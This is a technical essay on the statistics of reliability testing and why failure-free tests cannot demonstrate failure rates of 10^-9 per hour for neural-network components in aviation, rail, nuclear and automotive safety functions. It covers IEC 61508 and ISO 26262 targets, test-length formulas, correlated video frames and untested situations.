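# Why testing cannot demonstrate ultra-low failure rates for learned components

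## What a failure rate of one in a billion hours means

Aircraft controls, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems can kill people when they go wrong, and the engineers who build them usually work to a numerical limit on how often a dangerous failure may occur. For the most critical functions, the limit is one dangerous failure in ten million hours of operation, or sometimes one in a billion. Engineers have disputed since at least the early 1990s whether anyone can show that a computer program meets such a limit. The same question now arises for learned components, which are parts of a system, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. A network that finds pedestrians in a camera image, or a runway ahead of an aircraft, may be part of a function that carries one of these limits. Measuring its failure rate directly means running it,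 counting the failures and dividing by the hours, and at rates this low that takes far more hours than any practical test can provide.

### Failures per hour and failures per demand

A dangerous failure is a wrong or missing output that can lead to harm in the system where the component works. The failure rate, λ, is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation (for cars, often per mile). An hourly rate suits a function that works continuously, such as aircraft flight control, because it can fail at any point during a flight.

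A reactor shutdown system has to act only when something else has let the plant drift towards an unsafe state, so hours in which it isn't needed provide little evidence of its reliability. For safety functions like this, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives real examples of both per-demand and hourly requirements. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. For aircraft flight control, the typical figure is 10^-9 per flight hour.

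Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, mention measures other than failure rate, including the probability of completing a mission of fixed length without failure, and availability, the share of time a system is up, which matters for a telephone exchange or an airline booking system. They treat the choice of measure as a matter of judgment. Flight-control failures, for example, threaten safety most at take-off and landing, so a limit per flight may make more sense than a limit per hour. The choice also affects how strict a given figure is, since a limit of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission is ten times as strict as 10^-9 per hour.

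A rate such as one failure in a billion hours describes how often failures occur across the combined operating hours of many machines, not how long any one machine will last. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, while a flight computer is scrapped after a few decades.

### Why a program with fixed faults can fail at random

Physical parts fail because they wear out, break or are hit by radiation. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls these random hardware failures. According to the definitions quoted in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), they "can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element" and follow a probability distribution. A systematic failure has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. Systematic failures usually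 come from design faults, and software faults are design faults. Software does not wear out, so any fault in a program was there when it entered service, unless someone changed the code later.

The same is true of a trained network once its parameters are fixed. Unless it picks its outputs partly by chance, it gives the same answer, right or wrong, every time it receives the same image.

It still makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software. Butler and Finelli acknowledge in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, that a program considered alone is simply correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. In use, however, it receives a sequence of inputs that nobody can predict in detail. Suppose a pedestrian detector always misses a person who is carrying a large mirror at dusk. The fault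 is permanent and perfectly repeatable, but the time of the next failure is a matter of chance because it depends on when the car next meets such a person. According to Littlewood, "systematic" describes the mechanism that turns a fault into a failure, not the pattern of failures over time, which is uncertain whether the cause is a worn relay or a wrong line of code.

Butler and Finelli turn this into a small model. Let p be the probability that the next input makes the program fail, and let the program process K inputs per hour. If p stays constant and the inputs are independent of one another, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

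P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

The approximation holds because p is very small and the number of inputs is very large. The expression on the right is the formula for a hardware part with a constant failure rate, here λ = Kp. To an outside observer, the program therefore behaves like a component that breaks at random.

The product Kp also shows how small the failure probability per input must be to meet an hourly limit. Flight-control software typically takes in ten or more inputs a second. At ten a second, or 36,000 an hour, a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour allows a failure on about one input in 36 trillion.

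Since p depends on which inputs occur, it is a property of the program and its environment together. The operational profile is the set of frequencies with which different inputs and situations occur in real use. Changing the profile changes λ, even if the code and network weights stay the same. For example, the detector above has a higher failure rate in a street of furniture shops than on a motorway.

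Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, do not accept that software has a failure rate. They hold that software differs in kind from other components and that its reliability should be given as either one or zero. They mainly object to the assumption of a constant p. In one of their hypothetical examples, a program with a 16-bit counter works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. In another, a program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run correctly for 35,040 hours and then failed on the next leap day.

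These are good examples, but they support a narrower claim than the conclusion. Averaged over the years, the leap-day fault does have a rate, about one failure in 35,000 hours. The average does not show that a thousand copies of the program would all fail on the same morning. A constant rate is therefore an assumption that somebody has to defend for each system, and a clean record can be weaker evidence than the formula implies. This is a reason to trust test statistics less, but users still face an uncertain number of failures and want to know how many.

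The one-or-zero answer is of little use for a learned component. A network that recognises objects will be wrong on some inputs, so the answer would always be zero, and we would still need to know how often it fails. Existing standards set no probabilistic targets for software, on the ground that it fails systematically, but *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) proposes such targets for data-driven components, partly because some systematic faults very probably remain in them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) restates the opposing view that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind the failures. The two sides agree in part, since Littlewood, Butler and Finelli all think that software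 has a failure rate but deny that anyone can measure it when it is extremely low.

### The limits in force

The most general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and sets a range of tolerable failure for each. The table below lists the ranges as reproduced by Daniels and Tudor. Its last column converts the hourly rates into the average time between dangerous failures for one unit running continuously.

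| Level | Function that acts on demand: probability of failure on demand | Function in continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

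The two sets of ranges differ by a factor of ten thousand, which is roughly the number of hours in a year (8,766). A function that meets one demand a year and fails once in ten thousand demands fails about once in a hundred million hours. For such a function, the two columns are nearly equivalent.

The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and a third edition is close. The voting draft of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps a separate table of targets for each kind of function. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's 2026 summary of the new edition lists a clarification about artificial intelligence among the changes, but the related requirements extend only to the hazard and risk analysis and refer to outside guidance for the rest.

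The figure of one in a billion hours comes from aviation. The current US guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), grades failure conditions by their consequences. A catastrophic condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which corresponds to an average probability on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. For a hazardous condition, the next most severe category, the figure is 10^-7.

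The circular also tells where the billion came from, and the derivation is rougher than the number suggests. In the 1960s the British authorities who were certifying Concorde took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from the aircraft's systems, which left a budget of 10^-7 per hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared budget proved impractical. The authorities therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

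10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per hour

The values have not changed since.

Littlewood and Strigini consider a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each in service for 30 years. If a critical system has a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, the probability that it fails even once in the whole fleet is about 0.1. That probability corresponds to each aircraft flying about 3,300 hours a year, or nine hours a day, for a fleet total of 100 million hours. They don't consider this an unreasonable requirement, because the system is likely to be one of many on board. If each aircraft had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each with a rate of 10^-9 per hour, the same fleet should expect ten catastrophes over its lifetime.

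The 10^-9 figure does not cover design faults. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the requirement excluded software faults, and the FAA still offers its numbers only for hazards that are "statistically controllable". Mistakes in requirements, design or code are handled through a disciplined development process instead.

The rules for cars are similar. ISO 26262 assigns functions an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, the most demanding, and sets numerical targets for hardware. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives them as 10^-8 failures per hour for ASIL D and 10^-7 for ASIL B and C. An application note by the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) gives the same values and adds that the calculation excludes systematic failures. The current edition of the hardware part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), accordingly uses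 the term "probabilistic metric for random hardware failures". A successor, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), went out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, and its scope still limits this evaluation to random hardware failures. A processor could therefore meet the ASIL D target even if the network running on it failed to detect a cyclist every day.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that where people treat risk in numbers, it is unreasonable to exempt the software. They make this argument about software in general, and it seems right for learned components too. A passenger runs the same risk whether a crash begins with a cracked solder joint or a misread image, and holding the hardware to 10^-9 failures per hour does little for safety if the software fails a thousand times as often.

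Whatever the industry, the size of the number largely determines what testing can do. Butler and Finelli divide the scale into three regions:

- low reliability, with a failure rate above 10^-3 per hour, or more than one failure every six weeks of continuous running;
- moderate reliability, from 10^-3 down to 10^-7;
- ultra-high reliability, below 10^-7, or less than one failure in about 1,140 years.

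For functions in continuous use, SIL 1 and SIL 2 are in the moderate region, and SIL 3 and SIL 4 are in the ultra-high region. The aviation figure is well inside the ultra-high region. Some requirements are even stricter. Littlewood and Strigini cite a processor for urban trains whose failure rate limit was 10^-12 per hour.

### Required, achieved, demonstrated

A failure rate can be a requirement, a fact about a system, or a claim that somebody has to prove. Littlewood and Strigini treat these as three separate problems, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

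The failure rate a system must meet depends on where and how it is used. Analysts start from the harm that society will tolerate and work back to the failure rate the computer must meet, as the Concorde authorities did. That rate need not be extremely low. A surgical robot that replaces a fairly error-prone human procedure could lower the risk to patients with only moderate reliability.

Whether a system has achieved the rate depends on its faults and its operational profile. A mechanical engineer can, within limits, choose how reliable a part will be by setting its dimensions and materials, but a software designer has very little ability to plan a failure rate in advance. Still, a team may produce a program with no dangerous faults, through excellent work or luck.

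A program can meet the aviation limit without testing being able to demonstrate it. Suppose that faultless program runs for a year beside another whose failure rate is 10^-6 per hour, a thousand times the limit. The faultless one will finish the year without a failure, but the other has a more than 99% chance of doing the same, so the test would barely distinguish them. The case against testing as proof of ultra-high reliability rests on this difficulty, and it would hold even if every system in service were as safe as its builders believe.

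## How many failure-free hours or samples a target requires

Simple algebra gives the test time needed to distinguish a faultless program from one that fails once in a million hours.

The simplest design is the failure-free test. The tester fixes the length in advance, and the system passes only if no dangerous failure occurs in that time. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of getting through T hours is

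P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

A program that fails on average once in a million hours has a 42% chance of running for a hundred years without a failure and a 5% chance of running for 342 years without one. A failure-free record of 342 years would therefore be good evidence that a program fails less often than once in a million hours.

To design the test, start from the limit λ₀ that the system must meet and make T long enough that a system exactly at the limit would seldom pass. How seldom is a choice, expressed as the confidence level C. At 95% confidence, a system at the limit passes 5% of the time. In general

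e^(−λ₀T) = 1 − C, and so T = −ln(1 − C) / λ₀

Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, the test at 95% confidence lasts about 3/λ₀ hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A system with a failure rate above λ₀ is less likely to pass than one exactly at λ₀. For cars, miles can replace hours.

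The table gives the total running time for five limits. Its last column spreads the 95% test over 1,000 units running side by side.

| Limit, failures per hour | 50% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 95%, with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 6.9×10^4 hours (7.9 years) | 2.3×10^5 hours (26 years) | 3.0×10^5 hours (34 years) | 4.6×10^5 hours (53 years) | 12 days |
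| 10^-6 | 6.9×10^5 hours (79 years) | 2.3×10^6 hours (263 years) | 3.0×10^6 hours (342 years) | 4.6×10^6 hours (525 years) | 125 days |
| 10^-7 | 6.9×10^6 hours (790 years) | 2.3×10^7 hours (2,600 years) | 3.0×10^7 hours (3,400 years) | 4.6×10^7 hours (5,300 years) | 3.4 years |
| 10^-8 | 6.9×10^7 hours (7,900 years) | 2.3×10^8 hours (26,000 years) | 3.0×10^8 hours (34,000 years) | 4.6×10^8 hours (53,000 years) | 34 years |
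| 10^-9 | 6.9×10^8 hours (79,000 years) | 2.3×10^9 hours (263,000 years) | 3.0×10^9 hours (342,000 years) | 4.6×10^9 hours (525,000 years) | 342 years |

The length of the test depends far more on the failure-rate limit than on the confidence level. A limit ten times stricter makes the test ten times longer, whereas going from 90% to 99% confidence only doubles it. Accepting less confidence therefore saves little. Even at 50%, a limit of 10^-9 per hour takes 79,000 years of failure-free testing, and the result is hardly evidence. Engineers often quote the 50% figure as an estimate of λ after a test with no failures, but PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, a software vendor's reference guide, warns that this does not mean anyone is 50% confident in it. The figure is the failure rate at which the test would have had a 50% chance of producing no failures.

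Running many units at once helps more, provided that each receives different inputs, because copies of one program fed the same recording would all give the same answers. A thousand units can finish the 95% test for 10^-6 in about four months. For 10^-9 they need 342 years, and finishing within a year would take 342,000 units.

### Counting samples instead of hours

For a function that acts on demand, or a classifier that judges one image at a time, it is more natural to count trials. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − C gives

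n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. At 95% confidence the answer is again about 3 divided by the limit.

The two formulas give the same amount of testing. Since λ = Kp for a program that processes K inputs an hour, 3/p inputs take 3/(Kp) hours, which is 3/λ. For a network that processes ten images a second with a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, the test is about 10^14 images, or three billion hours of video.

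In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) apply the sample formula to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. To show at 95% confidence that the software misjudges fewer than 5%, 0.5% or 0.2% of under-age customers, they need 58.4, 597.6 or 1,496.3 test faces, which they round up to 60, 600 and 1,500, exactly 3/p.

Unusually, they also set the age threshold only after the test, just above the highest age that the software gave any under-age face. Every program passes such a test, and they warn that choosing the threshold late could make the software look more reliable than it is. But if the faces are a random sample, the bound still holds. The chance that more than a share p of future under-age customers would look older to the software than everyone in the sample is at most (1 − p)^n, the same expression as before. With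 a poor program, staff have to check more adults. In a simulated test with 600 under-age customers, the threshold was 26.9 years, and staff would have had to check 29% of adults.

A requirement counted in tests can take much less time to meet than one counted in hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, cites 4.61 million successful tests as enough to claim a failure probability of 10^-6 at 99% confidence. Ashmore's group at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tested a control algorithm already in service, running and checking 320 tests a second on one processor core. At that speed, 4.61 million tests take four hours. For real-time software, the requirement becomes 4.61 million hours, which Ashmore thinks is "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

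Testing can show a failure rate as low as one in a billion runs if the function is small enough. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) calculates that sampling alone needs three billion failure-free runs to show this at 95% confidence, which a 32-core machine at Ashmore's speed would finish in under four days. But the rate is per run, so a function that runs ten times a second could still fail about every three years. The calculation also assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs, and the speed depends on checking every answer automatically. For images, somebody has to supply the right answers, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that collecting enough labelled test data usually takes a great deal of time.

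The formula can also give the strictest limit that a finished test supports. Kaur applies it to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% at 95% confidence. The test is informative about a harm rate of one in a hundred, since a model with that rate would pass only 0.5% of the time. But a model with a harm rate of one in a thousand would pass 59% of the time.

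### The price of a failure, and the risk to good systems

A single failure is enough to fail a failure-free test, even for a system whose true failure rate is below the limit. A system ten times better than the limit averages 0.3 failures over a test long enough for 95% confidence. Its chance of having none is e^(−0.3), or 74%, so it fails the test 26% of the time. The chance that a good enough system passes is called the power of the test. For a system k times better than the limit, the power is 0.05^(1/k), which rises slowly as k increases. A system must be 58 times better than the limit to have a 95% chance of passing.

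Allowing a few failures makes the test fairer but longer. The number of failures in T hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT, so the chance of at most r failures at the limit is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^r/r!), where m = λ₀T

Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the second column of the table below.

| Failures allowed | Length at 95% confidence, as a multiple of 1/λ₀ | Length for a limit of 10^-7 per hour | Chance that a system twice as good as the limit fails | Chance that a system ten times as good fails |
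|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3,400 years | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5,400 years | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7,200 years | 61% | 3% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 8,800 years | 54% | 1% |

Allowing one failure lengthens the test by more than half. The increase is similar when the tester counts trials rather than hours. *CORE-RL* (2026) shows this for control policies learned by trial and error in simulation. Showing a failure probability below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 simulated episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

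The number of failures allowed has to be fixed before the test starts. Suppose a tester plans a failure-free test, sees one failure and then extends the run to the 4.7 in the second row. A system exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions raise that chance again.

Systems only slightly better than the limit are the hardest to pass reliably without also passing worse ones. A test that gives a system with half the limiting failure rate λ₀ a 90% chance of passing, and a system at the limit no more than a 5% chance, must run for about 25.5/λ₀ hours and allow up to 17 failures. For a limit of 10^-7 failures per hour, that is about 29,000 years.

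American defence programmes face the same trade-off at far lower reliability levels. STAT T&E COE (2013), a report on planning reliability tests, describes a "three times rule", which is different from the rule of three. The tester runs the system for three times the required mean time between failures and allows at most one failure. Passing gives only 80% confidence that the system meets the requirement. In the report's invented example, a drone must average at least 100 hours between failures, so the test lasts 300 hours. A drone that met the higher objective of 200 hours would still fail this test 44% of the time.

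### Waiting for the first failure

Butler and Finelli based their case against testing on a different calculation, the expected time until the first failure with various numbers of units on test. People often confuse these times with the lengths of failure-free tests. The system they considered had a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10^10 hours on average. The table lists their figures beside the failure-free test for the same limit.

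| Units on test | Expected wait for the first failure | Failure-free test at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

The middle column gives the average wait for a failure in a system exactly at the limit, with no confidence level. If 10,000 units ran for 114 years without a failure, the tester would have only 63% confidence that the system meets the limit, because a system exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of doing the same. Butler and Finelli knew that waiting for one failure proves little and offered the figures as minimums. They add that tests of fault-tolerant systems rarely use more than ten units because the systems are expensive.

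Their appendix describes a test that limits both the risk of rejecting a good system and the risk of accepting a bad one. The good system fails once in 10^10 hours on average and the bad one once in 10^9. To reject the good system only 5% of the time and accept the bad one only about 1% of the time, the tester has to continue until the third failure. With 10,000 units of the good system, the expected wait is 342 years. (This matches the last figure in the table by coincidence, since that figure comes from −ln 0.05 rather than from three failures.) If the tester stops at the first failure instead, the test accepts the bad system more than half the time.

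The 342-year figure somewhat overstates the test time needed. Under their rule, the system passes if the third failure comes after 8.18×10^9 total operating hours, so the tester can stop at that point if fewer than three failures have occurred. With 10,000 units running at once, reaching that total takes about 93 years.

### The table in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies the same arithmetic to existing software with a record of past use. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) reproduces its figures. For software in continuous use, SIL 1, the weakest band, allows up to 10^-5 failures per hour and requires 460,000 failure-free hours at 99% confidence. SIL 4, with a limit of 10^-8, requires 460 million. The requirements for functions that act on demand look far more manageable. A limit of 10^-4 failures per demand, the weak end of SIL 4,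 requires 30,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence or 46,000 at 99%.

These numbers are correct but easy to misread. The calculation gives the probability that a system at the limit would pass the test. The probability that a system which has passed meets the limit also depends on how many good and bad systems enter the test. Even Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a "more than 19-in-20" chance that the software meets its limit, which the calculation does not give.

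If ten of a hundred systems have failure rates ten times lower than the limit and the other ninety have rates just above it, a test at 95% confidence will pass about seven of the ten and four or five of the ninety. Nearly 40% of the systems that pass will therefore exceed the limit. If ninety systems were better than the limit and ten were worse, fewer than 1% of those that passed would exceed it. An assessor therefore needs a prior, as in Bayesian statistics, to turn a test result into the probability that a particular system meets the limit.

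A second misreading is to confuse a failure rate with a survival time. Nearly 500,000 hours without a failure give 99% confidence that the software's failure rate is below 10^-5 per hour. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on IEC 61508, instead states that they give 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. Software with a failure rate of exactly 10^-5 per hour has only a 37% chance of doing that.

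In a conference version of the work with Littlewood, Ladkin (2015) does not consider Annex D a helpful guide. Assessors had told Ladkin of developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records. In one of the paper's scenarios, a client has 10^8 failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. Annex D's table requires only 4.6×10^7 hours at 99% confidence, less than half of what the client has. Ladkin and Littlewood would still reject the claim because they doubt that the record meets the conditions on which the table depends.

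### What the formula assumes

The calculation holds only under four conditions:

- the system stays the same during the test and afterwards, so that its failure rate is constant;
- the trials are independent of one another;
- the inputs follow the operational profile of the intended use;
- someone notices every dangerous failure.

The first condition rules out updates, so hours from an earlier version do not count towards the new one. Retraining a network changes its weights and so creates a new version. Ladkin and Littlewood also require that software begin each trial in the same defined state, since memory left over from one run can affect the next. If some trials do not, the assessor has to identify them and leave them out of the count.

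The number of trials in a data set depends on how many of its samples are independent. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested networks that find cars in laser scans. They checked whether the share of wrong detections, among those the system accepts, stays below a limit when conditions change, for example from clear weather to rain. Their nuScenes data contain 6,019 scans, but these come from 150 drives of about 20 seconds each, and scans half a second apart show the same cars from almost the same place. When each scan counted as a trial, the study's two data sets gave a verdict in 168 of 240 comparisons. This fell to five of 240, all at a limit of 10%, when each recorded sequence counted as one trial. A limit of 1% needed about 370 independent sequences for the final test, and nuScenes could supply only 67.

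Kaur makes a similar correction for prompts that testers write as variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, they would carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) call the assumption of independence "only approximate, at best" for software that monitors a self-driving car. Assessors can still use a theorem from *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) to test how well a claim stands up to doubts about independence.

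Ladkin and Littlewood are strictest about the operational profile. The inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record, "not merely similar; but identical". In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a hidden maintenance mode, in which it no longer performs its safety function. That combination never occurs in the record. If the new application occasionally produces it, the software will sometimes fail, however long the record is.

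The calculation does not require the old and new use to be identical. If no input is more than twice as frequent in the new use as in the old, the failure rate can at most double, and a test twice as long covers the difference. A longer test does not solve the problem of the maintenance mode, because its input never occurred in the old use and sometimes occurs in the new, so there is no limit on the ratio between the two frequencies. Their objection to the operating-system record also goes too far. They treat everything the system receives between start-up and shut-down as one input, and doubt the record partly because such a long sequence will hardly ever recur. But a sample can be informative even if its members never recur, just as an opinion poll can describe a country without the pollster ever meeting the same people again. The client does have to show that past and future runs are samples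 of the same kind of use, which is difficult.

Most image collections fail this condition. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) point out in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that the people who build these collections choose categories and then gather whatever pictures they can find, which does not produce a random sample. They allow some exceptions. For example, all the X-rays that a hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample of its future X-rays if these change little from year to year, but not of another hospital's X-rays.

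The last condition is hard to meet because some failures leave no trace. Salako and Muhammad discuss a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not show the braking was necessary. To find out whether the monitor was wrong, analysts have to model what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their model. The required test length is inversely proportional to the share of failures noticed, so a tester who notices only half of them needs to test twice as long to establish the same limit. The tester also has to know that share to make the correction.

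## Why learned components make the test harder

The conditions of the failure-free test are already hard to meet for ordinary software. Neural networks present almost all of the same difficulties, and several are worse. Their error rates also start far above the limits the test is supposed to confirm.

### Converting hours into inputs

Safety limits are usually stated per hour, whereas developers measure a network's errors per image or per object. Butler and Finelli convert one into the other by solving their formula for p, the failure probability per input:

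p = −ln(1 − P) / (Kt)

For their ten-hour mission, with P at 10^-9 and ten inputs a second, p is 2.8×10^-15, or one failure in 360 trillion inputs.

Perception benchmarks measure failure rates far above the ultra-low range. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) compares 44 pedestrian detectors, made by training each of four network designs eleven times. The usual score for such detectors, the log-average miss rate, averages the share of pedestrians missed over settings that produce between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. At ten images a second, even the strictest setting produces a false alarm every ten seconds. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a detector missed 87.3% of the pedestrians in a set of frames chosen to be difficult, so that figure doesn't estimate the miss rate on an ordinary drive. But Goldman and Tsotsos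 put the error rate of the best image classifiers at about 1% even when the classifier may give five answers, which is more than twelve orders of magnitude above 2.8×10^-15.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because one wrong frame is seldom a dangerous failure. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, note that collision protection and adaptive cruise control react only to information that stays consistent over several measurement cycles. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and only ten misses in a row are dangerous. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 10^-20, which is low enough for any standard. If each miss had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.9^9, or about 0.4%. The error rate per frame is therefore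 a poor guide to the failure rate per hour unless we also know how long errors last.

Counting obstacles avoids part of this problem. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a car in a city has to recognise one obstacle a minute. A detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand fails 0.06 times an hour there. The same detector fails 0.001 times an hour on a country road with one obstacle an hour. To reach 10^-8 failures per hour in the city, it could miss only one obstacle in six billion, and showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on 18 billion obstacles without a miss.

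*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) estimates the two factors from separate data sets, one for failures per obstacle and one for obstacles per kilometre. Each factor gets its own confidence bound, and multiplying two 97.5% bounds gives a bound on failures per kilometre that holds with at least 95% confidence. Obstacle counts do not depend on the network, so they remain valid after retraining, but splitting the estimate does not reduce the 18 billion obstacles.

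Ordinary control software has to meet the same very low failure rate, but a simple program may meet it by having no dangerous faults. Nobody expects a network that recognises pedestrians to be free of dangerous faults.

### Frames that repeat one another

A camera that records a parked van for thirty seconds at ten frames a second produces 300 images of one situation. The correction that Kaur made for families of similar prompts works for video frames too:

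effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per scene, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two frames of the same scene. A million frames in scenes of 300, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 6,600 independent frames. After a failure-free test, a tester who treated all million frames as independent would claim an error rate below 3×10^-6, but 6,600 independent frames only justify claiming a rate below 4.5×10^-4.

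Recording the same scenes at twice the frame rate would add another million images but raise the effective sample size by only eleven, because that size depends mainly on the number of scenes.

The formula describes how much a measured error rate varies, so it is a rough guide for a test with no failures. It also requires a value for ρ, and such a test provides no data on how failures cluster. A cautious tester can set ρ to 1, which means counting each scene once, for a total of 3,333.

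Separate scenes can still be related. Berk and colleagues distinguish the causes of sensor errors by how long they last. A gust of rain, a low sun or a poorly reflecting object affects a sensor for a few seconds and causes bursts of errors. The weather lasts for hours and changes the error rate. The standard calculation requires independent errors and a constant error rate, and they conclude that car sensors meet neither requirement.

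If an assessor doubts that test outcomes are independent, a long run without failures can even reduce confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. The assessor also thinks there is some probability that outcomes are correlated. In the most extreme case, the system either passes every demand or fails every demand, and its probability of failing is just above one in 10,000, so it misses the target. This system has a 99.99% chance of passing a million demands in a row, compared with 0.005% for a system that fails independently once in 100,000 demands. A million passes are therefore evidence for the system that misses the target, and they lower the assessor's confidence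 that the target is met.

Salako and Zhao note that this can happen if the tests were all easy or the checker overlooked failures. The effect disappears if the assessor allows that the system might have no faults, because a faultless system would also explain a clean record of any length. Salako and Zhao do not allow for that possibility in self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning. Their calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, so it does not predict what a typical assessor would conclude. But it shows that a small, unexamined doubt about independence can outweigh any amount of testing.

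Conventional control programs also receive inputs that change slowly, and their failures cluster too. Reactor protection is an exception, because operators normally reset the system after each shutdown and the software starts each demand from the same state. A driving system is not reset between frames.

### Situations the tests leave out

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* separates use inside the intended scope from use outside it. The same split works for tested and untested situations. If a share ε of real use consists of situations that the tests could never have included, then

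failure probability = (1 − ε) × p(tested) + ε × p(untested)

Passing more tests lowers only the first term. Since the tests contain no information about p(untested), it could be as high as 1, so the worst-case failure probability is at least ε however many tests the network passes. The paper's example is a network that recognises stop signs on German public streets. To pass a test with 100,000 images, it must miss fewer than 149. If one in a thousand of the stop signs the cars encounter is outside Germany, the tests cannot rule out a failure probability of 10^-3, even if the network recognises all 100,000 signs.

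With a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, untested situations have to be extremely rare. If a car meets a situation once in a million hours and the network always fails in it, that situation alone produces a failure rate a thousand times the limit.

Situations that are merely under-represented cause a milder form of the problem. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, divide the demands on a nuclear protection system into classes. Let class i make up a share p_i of real demands and receive n_i failure-free tests. At 95% confidence, the failure probability is then at most

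3.0 × the largest value of p_i / n_i

In the worst case, all the failures are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use, because testing would be least likely to reveal them there.

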